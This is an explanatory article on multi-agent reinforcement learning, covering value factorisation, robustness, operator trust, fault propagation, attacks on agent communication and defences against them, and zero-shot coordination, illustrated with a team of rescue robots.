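# Robustness, transparency and human trust in multi-agent reinforcement learning

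## Teams of learning agents, and what it means to rely on them

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment. An agent is anything that takes in observations and selects actions, such as a robot, a traffic signal or a unit in a video game. The problem is cooperative when all the agents work towards a shared score, and engineers have tried cooperative teams on traffic lights, drones and power grids. Zhou, Liu and Tang (2023), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, review nine fields of application and conclude that a critical task for the next ten to twenty years is to make these systems trustworthy. This is harder than making a single agent trustworthy, because someone has to vouch for how the agents interact as well as for each agent.

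Suppose four robots are searching a collapsed apartment block for survivors. Each has a camera, a microphone and a short-range radio that concrete often blocks. The robots learned their search plan in simulation. A human operator stands outside with four video feeds and can take over any robot, or pull all of them out. The operator has to decide, minute by minute, whether to let them continue on their own.

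### The problem the team has to solve

Reinforcement learning puts a score in the place of the written plan. After each step the simulator issues a reward, a number that the designers chose as a stand-in for success, say ten points for each survivor the team locates. An agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses an action from what it has observed. Training adjusts the policies to raise the return, which is the total reward of an episode, usually with later rewards discounted. In the notation of Huh and Mohapatra (2023), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, slightly simplified for a shared reward, the return is

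$$G=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,r_t$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the discount factor. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, a survivor found at step 50 adds about 6 points to the return and not 10. A value function estimates the return that the team can expect from a given situation onwards.

The standard model of such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) defines it by nine elements.

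| Symbol | Element | In the rescue |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathbb{I}$ | The set of agents | The four robots |
| $\mathbb{S}$ | The possible states of the world, with probabilities for the starting state | Where the robots, rubble and survivors really are |
| $\mathbb{A}_i$ | The actions open to agent $i$ | Move, listen, lift |
| $T$ | The transition function: how likely each next state is, given the present state and everyone's actions | A beam shifts when two robots push it |
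| $R$ | The reward function: one number for the whole team | Ten points per survivor |
| $\mathbb{O}_i$ | The observations agent $i$ can receive | One robot's camera image and sound |
| $O$ | The observation function: how likely each set of observations is, given the actions and the state they led to | Dust hides a survivor from the camera |
| $\mathcal{H}$ | The horizon: the number of steps until the end | The length of the mission |
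| $\gamma$ | The discount factor | How much less a late rescue counts |

Two features of this model cause most of the difficulties. First, the robots share one reward, so a robot stuck behind a door gets the same ten points as the robot that found the survivor. Second, no robot has access to the state, only to its own history of observations and actions. Each robot's policy, which Amato calls a local policy, maps that history to an action. The four local policies together form the joint policy.

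The number of possible joint policies is enormous. If each robot has five actions and two possible observations, a sound or silence, it can face 15 different observation histories over four steps. By Amato's formula, that allows about 30 billion deterministic policies for one robot and about 9 × 10⁴¹ for the team. A fifth step raises the team's figure to about 5 × 10⁸⁶. Solving a finite Dec-POMDP exactly is NEXP-complete, so in practice the effort can grow doubly exponentially. A deployed team therefore runs whatever good solution training happened to find, and nobody can certify it by checking the alternatives.

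### Training together, acting apart

Most methods make the search easier by using more information in training than the robots will have in the building. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls this centralised training with decentralised execution and describes it as the dominant approach to cooperative problems. In the simulator, the training program has access to the full floor plan, the survivors' positions and all four robots' actions, but in the building robot $i$ has only its local policy and its own history.

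One way to use the extra information is a centralised critic, a network that estimates the team's expected return from what all the agents did and observed. Training uses these estimates to correct each agent's policy. MADDPG, COMA and MAPPO are well-known algorithms of this kind. Engineers discard the critic after training, which leaves the operator without its estimates of how well the whole team is placed.

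Extra information during training can also lead agents to learn the wrong behaviour. Amato illustrates this with Dec-Tiger, a standard puzzle in which agents face two doors, one with a tiger behind it. Listening gives a noisy hint, and several hints that agree make it much safer to open a door. A critic that uses only the true state assigns just one value to each position of the tiger, so an agent that has listened ten times scores no better than one that has not listened at all. Agents trained on those values would guess at a door instead of listening. Rescue robots trained this way could learn not to stop and listen for tapping. Critics that use the agents' histories as well as the state avoid this error, and Amato reports that they often perform best. He also notes that centralised critics in general have less of an advantage than people assume. Under mild assumptions, they are equivalent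 in theory to critics that each agent trains for itself, and the two often perform about equally well in experiments.

Parameter sharing is a simpler form of centralisation. All four robots use the same neural network, which is trained on every robot's experience. They can still behave differently because each robot inputs its own history, often along with a number that identifies it. The method takes little computation and scales well, but the robots all share the same blind spots because they use the same weights.

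### Value factorisation and QMIX

Another family of methods, called value factorisation, trains one estimate of the team's value and builds it from separate estimates, one per agent. Value decomposition networks, the earliest popular version in deep learning, add the agents' estimates together. QMIX replaces the sum with a more flexible function. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020) describe it at length in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

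It works as follows. Each robot's network takes in that robot's history and outputs a value $Q_i$ for every action open to it. The values of the chosen actions enter a mixing network, which outputs a single number for the team, $Q_{tot}$. Training compares $Q_{tot}$ with the reward that arrived plus the discounted estimate for the next step, and adjusts all the networks to shrink the gap. The weights of the mixing network depend on the full state, but they can never be negative, which guarantees that

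$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i}\ge 0 \quad\text{for every agent } i.$$

$Q_{tot}$ is monotonic in each agent's value, so when one robot's value rises and the others stay the same, the team's value cannot fall. If each robot picks the action that maximises its own $Q_i$, their joint action therefore maximises $Q_{tot}$. Researchers call this agreement the individual-global-max principle. Four robots with five actions each compare 20 values in total, whereas a search over joint actions would compare 625. After training, the mixing network is no longer needed, and each robot acts on its own $Q_i$.

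This restriction means that QMIX cannot represent some situations correctly. Suppose two robots are at a beam with a survivor underneath. If both lift, the team earns 10. If one lifts while the other goes on searching, the beam slips and the team loses 10. If both go on searching, they earn 2. Whether one robot should lift depends on what the other does at the same moment. A monotonic function cannot represent this, because it has to rank lifting either above or below searching, whatever the partner does. The ranking it learns depends on what the robots try in training. If each searches nine times in ten, they lift together only once in a hundred attempts, and the monotonic function with the smallest average squared error values lifting together at about −9, although the true value is 10. Both robots therefore go on searching. Rashid and colleagues acknowledge a general result of this kind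 from Mahajan and colleagues (2019), who showed that the restriction can keep QMIX from finding the best policy and that more random exploration makes the problem worse.

It is less clear how much this matters in practice. QMIX beat the simple sum, COMA and independently trained agents in Rashid and colleagues' own experiments, and it is still a common baseline. Later methods such as QPLEX can represent every case in which individual and joint choices agree. *Beyond Monotonicity* (2025) drops the constraint, on the hypothesis that individual and joint choices will come to agree anyway if training uses little random exploration.

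People can misread a team's intentions from its agents' values. Amato points out that, in the additive version, an agent's $Q_i$ is strictly a utility and does not estimate any particular return. The same is true of QMIX, where the mixing network can stretch or shrink each robot's values before combining them. An operator who saw "robot 3: 7.2" on a screen could compare that value with those of robot 3's other options, but could not use it to forecast how the mission will go or to measure robot 3's contribution.

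### Where researchers test these teams

Collapsed buildings make poor laboratories, and much of the evidence comes from games. Four of them recur throughout the literature:

- The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge gives each agent one unit in a StarCraft II skirmish and only local observations, against the game's built-in opponent.
- Overcooked puts cooks in a cramped kitchen, where they must divide the work of preparing and serving dishes without getting in each other's way.
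- Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players who see everyone's cards except their own and depend on a limited supply of hints.
- Level-based foraging places agents of different strengths on a grid with food that they can collect only if the strengths of the agents beside it add up to enough.

A good score on one of these benchmarks is weaker evidence than it seems. Amato describes the StarCraft challenge as nearly fully observable, which is why critics with the Dec-Tiger flaw still do well on it.

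### Robustness and resilience

A high return in training shows how well a team performs under training conditions. In the building, a camera lens may crack, a motor may stick, or smoke may fill a corridor that was clear in every simulated run. Each is a perturbation, meaning a change to observations, messages, actions or the environment that was absent in training. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) ran 82,620 experiments for *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, which separates two questions about perturbations that earlier work often treated as one.

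Robustness concerns performance while the perturbation is present. Li and colleagues define it as the expected return of a joint policy $\pi$ over a set of perturbations $\mathcal{U}$. In condensed notation:

$$J_{\text{rob}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{u,\,s_0}\big[\,G(\pi,s_0,u)\,\big],\qquad u\in\mathcal{U}$$

$G(\pi,s_0,u)$ is the return of an episode that starts in state $s_0$ and runs with the perturbation $u$ in force. To estimate the average, a tester draws a perturbation and an ordinary starting state, lets the team act, notes the return, and repeats. Resilience concerns what happens afterwards:

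$$J_{\text{res}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{u,\,s_u}\big[\,G_{t_u}(\pi,s_u,\varnothing)\,\big],\qquad u\in\mathcal{U}$$

Here the episode begins at time $t_u$, in the disturbed state $s_u$ in which the perturbation left the team. $G_{t_u}$ counts the rewards from then on, and $\varnothing$ means that no perturbation is still acting. In the example, the robots are scattered and one lies on its side, but the smoke has cleared.

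Li and colleagues illustrate the difference between robustness and resilience with a city's power grid. A robust grid keeps running despite the sensor noise, small voltage swings and shifts in local demand that occur all the time. An earthquake may black out whole districts. In that case, robustness is how much supply survives the shock, and resilience is how well the grid stabilises and resumes service afterwards.

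A team can recover well from many kinds of unusual starting states and still fail under constant noise. Li and colleagues describe policies that fail this way because small errors keep pushing them into the wrong action. Other policies tolerate constant noise but fail when they start from an unusual state, often because they rarely encountered one in training.

Both formulas average absolute returns, so they need careful interpretation. A team that does well under nine perturbations but abandons a survivor under the tenth can still have a decent average, which is why much of the research on robustness looks at the worst case. The formulas also don't measure how far a team's score falls when conditions change. If one team scores 100 undisturbed and 60 in smoke, and another scores 55 and 54, the first is more robust by this definition, even though its score dropped by 40 per cent and the other's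 barely changed. An operator would therefore want to see both teams' scores with and without smoke.

Resilience has a looser meaning elsewhere. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, describes it as both withstanding unexpected adverse events and returning to normal function after one. The narrower sense, recovery alone, is more useful for a team of robots because it requires a separate test.

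### Transparency, interpretability and explanation

None of these measures helps an operator decide whether to stop robot 2 when it walks away from a stairwell. The operator needs some information about what the team is doing and why. NIST distinguishes between transparency, which covers what happened, explainability, which covers how the system reached its decision, and interpretability, which covers why it reached that decision, in terms that are meaningful to the user. A log showing that robot 2 left the stairwell at 14:06 provides only transparency.

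Work on learned policies tends to use slightly different definitions. Transparency is the broad term for how well a person can find out what a team will do and why, and interpretability and explanation are two ways to achieve it. An interpretable policy has a form that a person can follow directly, such as a short list of if-then rules. An explanation is a separate account, in words, pictures or examples, of a policy that may itself be unreadable. Most trained policies are large neural networks, which are not interpretable and do not come with explanations. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) still lists the lack of transparency and interpretability as a critical limitation. It adds that ranking inputs by their importance to the output, a popular method in other machine learning, carries over only in part.

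Unlike a readable policy, an explanation can be clear and plausible but wrong. Suppose the screen reports that robot 2 left because it detected a sound upstairs. Robot 2 may have detected one, but its policy may send it upstairs whenever robot 4's radio goes quiet, whether or not there is a sound. A faithful explanation matches what determined the behaviour, and the way to check is to replay the moment without the sound and see whether robot 2 still leaves. NIST's draft principles for explainable AI, which the law firm Wiley summarised in *Can AI Explain Itself?*, require an explanation to be understandable and, separately, to reflect correctly the process that produced the output. In a team, that process often involves another agent, so an explanation that covers only robot 2's own sensors can be accurate in every detail and still leave out the cause.

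### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) distinguishes trust, reliance and trustworthiness, and research on human operators still uses these distinctions. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is a behaviour, such as leaving a team of robots in autonomous mode. Trustworthiness is the system's actual capability to do the job. Trust influences reliance but does not fully determine it. An operator may trust the robots completely and still steer by hand because handing over control takes longer than the task. Another may have misgivings but leave the robots alone because four video feeds are too many to follow. An experiment that records only how often people intervene therefore measures reliance rather than trust.

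Calibrated trust is trust that matches the system's capability. Overtrust exceeds that capability and leads to misuse, while distrust falls short of it and leads people to leave a capable system unused. Lee and See give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. A display that makes people more confident in a team of agents is therefore harmful if the team's capability does not justify that confidence.

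Trust also needs to match the robots' capability in each situation, not just on average. If the robots choose well 95 per cent of the time in clear corridors and 65 per cent in smoke, and spend equal time in each, an operator who assumes 80 per cent throughout has the average right but underestimates them in clear corridors and overestimates them in smoke. Lee and See use three terms to describe what this operator's trust lacks. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability. Temporal specificity is how closely trust follows changes in capability from moment to moment. Functional specificity is whether trust attaches to particular parts of the system or to the system as a whole.

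Functional specificity is the hardest of these to get right for a team. When robot 3's camera cracks, an operator with low functional specificity loses confidence in all four robots and may recall the three that still work. Distrusting robot 3 alone is sound only if the other three keep behaving as before, and they may not, because they learned their policies in a simulator where robot 3 could see.

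## How a fault in one agent spreads to the team

A fault in robot 3 can disrupt the other three robots even when they are working properly. Suppose the crack in robot 3's camera leaves a dark patch on every image. Robot 3 mistakes the patch for a hole in the floor and turns back. It also broadcasts the hole's position, so robots 1 and 2 plan a detour around a hole that does not exist. Robot 4 keeps waiting for robot 3 beside a beam that takes two robots to lift.

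This fault began as a wrong observation and led to a wrong action and a false message. Other faults start after the observation. A motor can make the wrong movement even when the robot's observation is correct, a radio can lose or garble a message, and a flat battery can take a robot out of the mission for good. Teammates cope with some of these faults more easily than others. A robot that has shut down is fairly easy to notice, but one that keeps moving wrongly still appears to be working with the team, so the others go on relying on it.

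Even when faults occur independently in different robots, their effects may not be independent. *SIGMA* (2026) argues that the effects of noise in agents' observations tend to cluster among agents whose tasks interact, and that they vary by agent and team structure.

### Why cooperation amplifies a fault

When robots work separately, a fault in one mostly doesn't affect the others. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a run in which 96 real robots gathered training data at their own stations. Robot 20 lost the link to a motion sensor in its base and was back at work 13 minutes later, while the rest of the fleet carried on.

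A fault can do more harm in a cooperating team. In *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction*, Mguni, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out that most successful training methods assume every agent will reliably carry out the actions its policy selects. This assumption lets a robot coordinate with a teammate on the far side of a wall, because training has shaped its behaviour around what that teammate normally does. But when the teammate malfunctions, the robot still acts as if it were working normally.

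The beam shows what this costs. Let the team earn 10 if both robots lift, lose 5 if one lifts alone, and get 0 if neither does. If the partner lifts with probability $p$, a robot that lifts earns the team, on average,

$$10p-5(1-p)=15p-5,$$

which is above zero only if $p$ is greater than 1/3. In training the partner lifted 98 times in 100, say, so lifting earned 9.7 and the robot learned to lift every time. Now the partner's motor develops a fault and it lifts only one time in five. The old habit earns −2 per attempt. Waiting would be better, although it isn't free, because the team still loses 5 whenever the faulty partner lifts alone. Waiting therefore earns $-5p$, or −1. Lifting is the better choice only when $p$ is above 1/4.

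The fault lowers the team's score by 11.7 points per attempt, and a healthy robot that adapted perfectly could recover only one of those points because the task needs two working robots. It could recover more if it had a better option, such as fetching robot 4 to replace the faulty partner, but a robot that always lifts will never discover this. It will also repeat its mistake, so the team's total after twenty attempts is −40.

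The robot's own value estimate doesn't reveal the fault either. The robot learned that lifting at this beam is worth about 9.7 by working with a partner that almost always lifted. Unless the robot can detect the broken motor and has encountered a similar fault in training, the estimate stays at 9.7 while the team loses points.

### The first demonstration

*On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) was the first paper to show how much damage one agent can do to a trained cooperative team. Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues used QMIX to train a team for the StarCraft map 2s3z, where each side has five units, two Stalkers and three Zealots. They then interfered with the observations of one Stalker on the team and left the other four agents alone. The team's win rate dropped from 98.9 per cent to zero, and its average reward from 20 to 9.4.

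The attack has two stages. The attacker first learns, through trial and error, which actions by the Stalker would harm the team most in the long run. This requires only running the team and recording the results. The attacker then alters the Stalker's observation until the Stalker's own network selects the harmful action. In the experiments, this second stage required access to the network's parameters and to the observations. The alterations totalled 8.3 on average across 96 input features that each range from −1 to 1, which is about 4 per cent of the total range.

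In the replays, the Stalker walked away from its team at the start and hid until the others were almost defeated. It then went towards the enemy and died. Sometimes it drew teammates along with it.

A simpler test in the same paper is more relevant to ordinary breakdowns. Lin and colleagues took direct control of the Stalker and made it act at random. The team won 3.4 per cent of its games, with an average reward of 11.1, so most of the damage did not depend on choosing harmful actions.

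The experiments also show that a joint value estimate is misleading once an agent errs. QMIX learns the team's value, $Q_{tot}$, on the assumption that every agent will choose its best action. When Lin and colleagues had the Stalker take whichever action $Q_{tot}$ ranked lowest, the reward fell to 10.6, but the actions that the attacker had found by trial and error brought it down to 9.4. An action's estimated value includes later rewards and assumes that every agent will play well from then on. That may be nearly true after a single slip, but a unit with a lasting fault errs again at the next step.

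It is harder to tell how much of the collapse comes from failed coordination. A team with one useless unit is fighting four against five, and might lose many games even if the other four adapted perfectly. The paper does not compare this team with one that plays a unit short, so its results do not separate the loss of fighting strength from the other units' misplaced reliance on the faulty one. The results also come from one map and one training algorithm.

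### Broken sensors, unfamiliar motors and missing drones

Later experiments include faults that could happen by accident. *From Pixels to Cooperation* (2025) reports a test in which one agent's microphone went silent on a random half of the steps. The paper's main method keeps a running prediction of the situation, and the agent continues from its last prediction when the sound is missing. With this method, the team's success rate fell from 91.4 to 85.2 per cent. With a simpler version that joins sight and sound into one long input, it fell to 30.9 per cent. The fault was the same in both cases, so the size of the damage depended on how the affected agent handled the missing data.

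*One Policy, Many Bodies* (2026) describes a case much like the beam, in which four simulated bodies carry a table together. The bodies had builds that were not used in training, and the motors in two of them also responded to commands with unfamiliar strength. Under one existing method, these two lost and regained contact with the table several times and then fell, and the table tipped over. Under another, one of the two held the rim only briefly, but the other three took the load and reached the target. The beam has no such margin because it needs two lifters.

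Mguni and colleagues studied malfunctions in which an agent temporarily loses all control of its actions, as it might with a stuck actuator or a corrupted control module. They find that small teams are especially vulnerable because they have little redundancy when one member fails. The evidence for this is indirect. Training with malfunctions, a form of adversarial training, raised the return under faults by 114.9 per cent in a StarCraft scenario with three units and by 9.3 per cent in one with eight. The smaller team's larger gain fits the explanation, although the two scenarios may differ in other ways.

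The harm a fault does also depends on when it happens. A robot that freezes in an empty corridor may have no effect on the others, but the same robot can block the whole team if it freezes in a doorway. In a traffic simulation, Mguni and colleagues trained an additional agent to decide when a malfunction would do most harm, and it concentrated on intersections and the points where cars enter and leave. *Interpretable Failure Analysis in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2026) also examines timing. It injects the same wrong action at different moments of one episode and predicts more damage when the faulty agent has more influence over a teammate.

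Losing an agent completely can do surprisingly little harm. Lamenza, de Souza and Endler (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes*, simulated drones that collect readings from sensors on the ground, and permanently removed drones mid-mission. Policies trained with one to eight drones completed about 99 per cent of missions at each of three failure rates, including zero. A harsher test started with five drones and raised the chance of failure per step as far as 100 per cent, at which point four of the five disappear after the first step. The policy trained on varying team sizes kept a high success rate throughout, while the success rate of a policy trained only with five drones fell sharply.

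Experience with smaller teams seems to have been enough here, since adding failures to the training brought no consistent benefit. But the task is forgiving, because a single drone can do the work of five if it has the time, and a failed drone vanishes at once from its teammates' observations, so they never wait for it. Lamenza and colleagues note that they tested only clean shutdowns in simulation, with reliable information sharing within the team. Each policy also came from a single training run. A drone that kept flying but stopped collecting data would be a harder test, because its teammates might leave sensors for it to handle.

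### When a message is worse than silence

Agents trained with messages learn to rely on them for information they cannot observe themselves. Losing those messages can harm a team's performance, but replacing them with poor guesses can be worse, as Hu, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *Retrofitting Multi-Agent Systems for Harsh Communication Environments via Latent Dynamics Prediction*. Their experiment involved no attacker. They trained StarCraft teams with perfect communication and then dropped 90 per cent of the messages. The table gives the percentage of games the teams won under different ways of handling the missing messages.

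| Scenario | No messages lost | Herald | Gaps left out | Gaps filled by simple prediction | All messages discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8m (8 agents) | 81.8 | 79.2 | 74.3 | 36.8 | 51.6 |
| 2s3z (5 agents) | 80.8 | 79.3 | 61.9 | 36.0 | 50.6 |
| 3s_vs_3z (3 agents) | 93.0 | 91.6 | 81.4 | 51.6 | 70.9 |
| 5m_vs_6m (5 agents) | 39.3 | 30.1 | 8.8 | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| corridor (6 agents) | 57.9 | 52.5 | 13.5 | 8.1 | 6.1 |

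The simple prediction of missing messages comes from the team's own learned model of how situations develop. In four of the five scenarios, teams that relied on it won fewer games than teams that ignored every message, even those that arrived. Hu and colleagues' method, Herald, also predicts missing messages, but it tracks each teammate's state across long gaps and gives each prediction a confidence that determines its weight. On average, it recovered 92.1 per cent of the win rate achieved with perfect communication, without retraining the team.

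Some tasks tolerate long gaps in communication without such help. In *Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance* (2026), groups of four robots crossing each other's paths still reached their goals reliably with messages switched off 75 per cent of the time. Performance declined gradually and was clearly worse at 95 per cent.

False messages can do more harm than no messages, because they can send the receiver to the wrong place. *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) compared communicating agents with an agent that does not communicate. In one task, nine agents with short-range sensors search for food and share what they observe. When an attacker had learned which false messages would most harm one agent, that agent sometimes scored below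 the one without communication. An agent that receives messages can learn to go where they point instead of learning to search for itself, and an attacker can exploit this. *Mis-spoke or mis-lead* (Xue, Rabinovich and colleagues, 2021) found that many of the leading communication methods of the time were vulnerable to such attacks.

Mitchell, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *Gaussian Process Based Message Filtering for Robust Multi-Agent Cooperation*, measured this effect in a team of six agents that had to visit every open cell of a map. Without communication, each agent covered 7.6 per cent of the area in the first 58 steps. When five cooperating agents communicated with a self-interested sixth, which had learned to manipulate them so that it could cover more ground itself, the five covered only 5.8 per cent each.

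Learned communication can also have weak points that don't show up in averages. *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counted how often each pair of agents exchanged messages under two existing methods. Under one, 30 per cent of the channels carried nearly 70 per cent of the traffic. If a random 30 per cent of the channels fail, the team loses 30 per cent of its traffic on average, but if the busiest 30 per cent fail, it loses more than twice as much. A team can therefore pass many tests with random radio failures and still depend on one link between two robots.

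### What filtering and redundancy recover

The most direct defence is to check messages against each other. Agents close together observe overlapping parts of the world, so their messages should agree. In Mitchell and colleagues' method, each agent calculates how likely each neighbour's message is to be truthful and gives doubtful messages less weight. In the mapping task, this raised each cooperating agent's coverage from 5.8 to 11.3 per cent, above the 7.6 per cent without communication. The filter barely reduced performance when every agent was honest. A cruder filter that takes the median of all incoming messages cut an honest team's coverage to 71 per cent of its normal level, because it discarded most of the useful information.

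Sun and colleagues offer a guarantee against a limited number of false messages. In the food task, each agent receives eight messages, which form 28 different pairs. The agent works out what it would do from each pair alone, then takes the most common action, or the median if actions are continuous, such as acceleration. If two of the eight messages are false, 15 of the 28 pairs contain only honest messages. These honest pairs are a majority, so the median must lie within the range of actions they support. For a choice between separate actions, the guarantee requires the winning action to get at least 14 votes, because the false messages can influence 13. With three false messages, only ten honest pairs remain and the guarantee no longer holds, although the method still did better than undefended agents in the experiments.

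The four rescue robots would benefit less from this. Each receives three messages, so it can tolerate one false one, but to keep an honest majority it has to consider the messages one at a time and can never combine what two teammates report. Voting also requires several teammates to know about the same thing. If only robot 3 has detected a survivor, a majority vote treats its true message the same as a false one.

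Redundant communication can make a team less dependent on any one channel. Ma and colleagues retrain a team while another program blocks its most important channels, which forces the agents to spread their communication more evenly. This made teams more robust than two other training methods did and improved their performance under normal conditions. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes that agents relay what their neighbours sent, so that a receiver can compare copies that travelled by different routes. The method is for exchanging model parameters during learning, but the reason for comparing copies applies more widely: a filter that rejects only implausible messages lets through plausible false ones.

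### What attacks reveal about ordinary faults

Much of this evidence comes from deliberate attacks, whereas a rescue team is more likely to meet dust, heat and flat batteries. Sun and colleagues argue that natural disturbances are no worse than attacks, which is true of the worst possible attack. If a team scores at least 60 under the worst possible change to one robot's messages, it will also score at least 60 under any accidental change to them. A defence guaranteed to work against arbitrary false messages therefore also works when a broken radio corrupts them.

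That argument depends on the limits of the attack, though, and accidents can exceed them. Lin and colleagues altered one agent's observations by a small amount, but smoke can blind all four robots at once, and robots that share the same network may all misread the same shadow. A majority vote is useless if all three messages are false. Resistance to one type of fault also may not carry over to another.

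Conversely, a disastrous result under attack may be a poor guide to the effect of accidents. In a second experiment by Mitchell and colleagues, six agents combined their observations to solve a classification problem. A faulty agent raised the others' average error, as measured by the training loss, by 4.7 per cent, while an agent that had learned to mislead them raised it by 578 per cent. Hu and colleagues found a similar ordering when 90 per cent of genuine messages were lost. Messages designed to change the receiver's decision did the most harm, random alterations did less, and old messages presented as new did the least. When random alterations affected only 10 of a message's 33 fields, the team could win more often than with no false messages, because the other 23 fields were correct and the agents had little other information.

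For the Stalker there was hardly any such gap, as the team won 3.4 per cent of games with random actions and none under the attack. This is probably because random actions took away a fifth of the team's fighters, while the faulty agent in the classification task only added one bad message to several good ones. An attack result is therefore much more informative when the same team has also faced a random fault in the same agent. If the random fault does nearly as much damage, the team depends on that agent, and an ordinary breakdown could defeat the team.

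## Why agents fail with partners they did not train with

A team can fail even when every robot in it works. Suppose robot 3 breaks down for good and the operator replaces it with one from a second batch, which was trained in the same simulator and for the same reward, but in a separate run. Two short radio pulses came to mean "survivor here" in the first batch and "way blocked" in the second. When the new robot reaches a blocked stairwell, it sends two pulses, and the other robots set off towards it.

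The pulses are a convention, an arbitrary way of coordinating that works only if all partners share it. Conventions come from self-play, which pairs an agent with copies of itself. Either meaning of the pulses would have earned the same reward, so each training run settled on one by chance, and switching would not have raised the reward. Cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs, exposes mismatched conventions. The goal is for agents to work well with a new partner from the first meeting, which researchers call zero-shot coordination.

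### The lever game

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate the problem with a game in which two players who cannot communicate each pull one of ten levers. If they pull the same lever, the team earns that lever's payoff, and otherwise it earns nothing. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. The levers have no numbers or positions, so the players can tell them apart only by their payoffs.

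Two copies of an agent that train together soon agree on one of the nine levers worth 1 and score 1 every time. Agents from separate runs have probably settled on different levers, so they match one time in nine and score 0.11 on average. They would score 0.9 if both chose the 0.9 lever, the only one that a stranger can single out. More self-play cannot fix this, since the agents already have the highest score available in training. Hu, Lerer and colleagues note that methods such as value decomposition networks would never choose the 0.9 lever.

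The same thing happens in Hanabi, where players depend on hints about cards they cannot see. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of a pair that uses the hint "blue" to mean "play your leftmost card". An outsider given that hint learns only which cards are blue. *Generalized Beliefs for Cooperative AI* (2022) reports a set of policies that averaged 23.97 points out of 25 in self-play and 6.26 in cross-play.

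### Removing the arbitrary choices

Other-Play, the remedy that Hu, Lerer and colleagues propose, trains an agent with a partner whose arbitrary choices keep changing. It looks for the joint policy

$$\pi^{*}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\big[\,J(\pi^{1},\phi(\pi^{2}))\,\big]$$

where $J$ is the expected return, $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ are the two players' policies, and $\Phi$ is the set of symmetries, meaning relabellings of states, observations and actions that leave the game unchanged. Self-play maximises the same return without any relabelling.

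In the lever game, the relabellings shuffle the nine identical levers and leave the tenth where it is. Suppose an agent pulls the 0.9 lever with probability $q$ and otherwise pulls one of the nine. Both players pull the 0.9 lever with probability $q^2$. Both pull one of the nine with probability $(1-q)^2$, and after the shuffle these match only one time in nine. The agent's return is therefore

$$0.9\,q^{2}+\tfrac{1}{9}(1-q)^{2},$$

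which is 0.11 at $q=0$ and reaches its maximum of 0.9 at $q=1$.

To use Other-Play, an existing training program only has to give each player its own random relabelling at the start of every episode. *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) explains that in Hanabi the symmetries are the 120 permutations of the five card colours. One player's blue may be the other's green, so a rule that gives blue a special meaning stops working and the agents drop it. A rule that treats all colours alike, such as "any colour hint means play your newest card", would work despite the relabelling. Two training runs could still settle on different rules of that kind.

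The method assumes that the designer knows the symmetries. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, note that finding them is computationally hard. They instead train a sequence of agents, each of which learns to play with the one before it. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes how to learn a broader set of equivalences than relabelling alone provides.

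Other-Play also assumes that the future partner reasons the same way, which is a strong assumption when the partner is a person. Real levers have positions, and two people might both choose the one on the far left. Economists call such an obvious choice a focal point. Focal points depend on shared experience, which the lever game deliberately leaves out.

*Off-Belief Learning* (2021) deals with how an agent infers the reasons for its partner's actions. A self-play agent can learn that its partner hints "blue" only when the leftmost card is playable. An off-belief agent instead interprets every past move as if it came from a fixed policy that the designer chose, such as one that acts at random. Since a random player hints "blue" for no reason, the hint reveals only which cards are blue. For future moves, the agent assumes that both players will follow the policy it is now learning.

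Training runs that start from the same fixed policy provably arrive at the same result, so separately trained agents agree. Without relying on conventions, the agents scored 20.92 in Hanabi, about three points less than the best self-play agents. Designers can then repeat the procedure with the new policy as the fixed one, which reintroduces some conventions in an order that separate runs share. The agents' cross-play scores were higher than those of earlier methods, particularly when the procedure was repeated. Agents trained with the basic form of the method treat a partner's moves as having no hidden meaning, so they will miss the meaning when a partner does use a convention.

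### Practising with many partners, or in many places

Other methods give the agent practice with a range of conventions without trying to change them. Much of this work uses the Overcooked kitchens that Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) introduced in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. They built a simple model of human play from recorded games and paired it with agents trained by self-play. These agents did very well with copies of themselves, but with the human model they did significantly worse than agents trained for human partners. The pattern was the same but weaker in games with real people.

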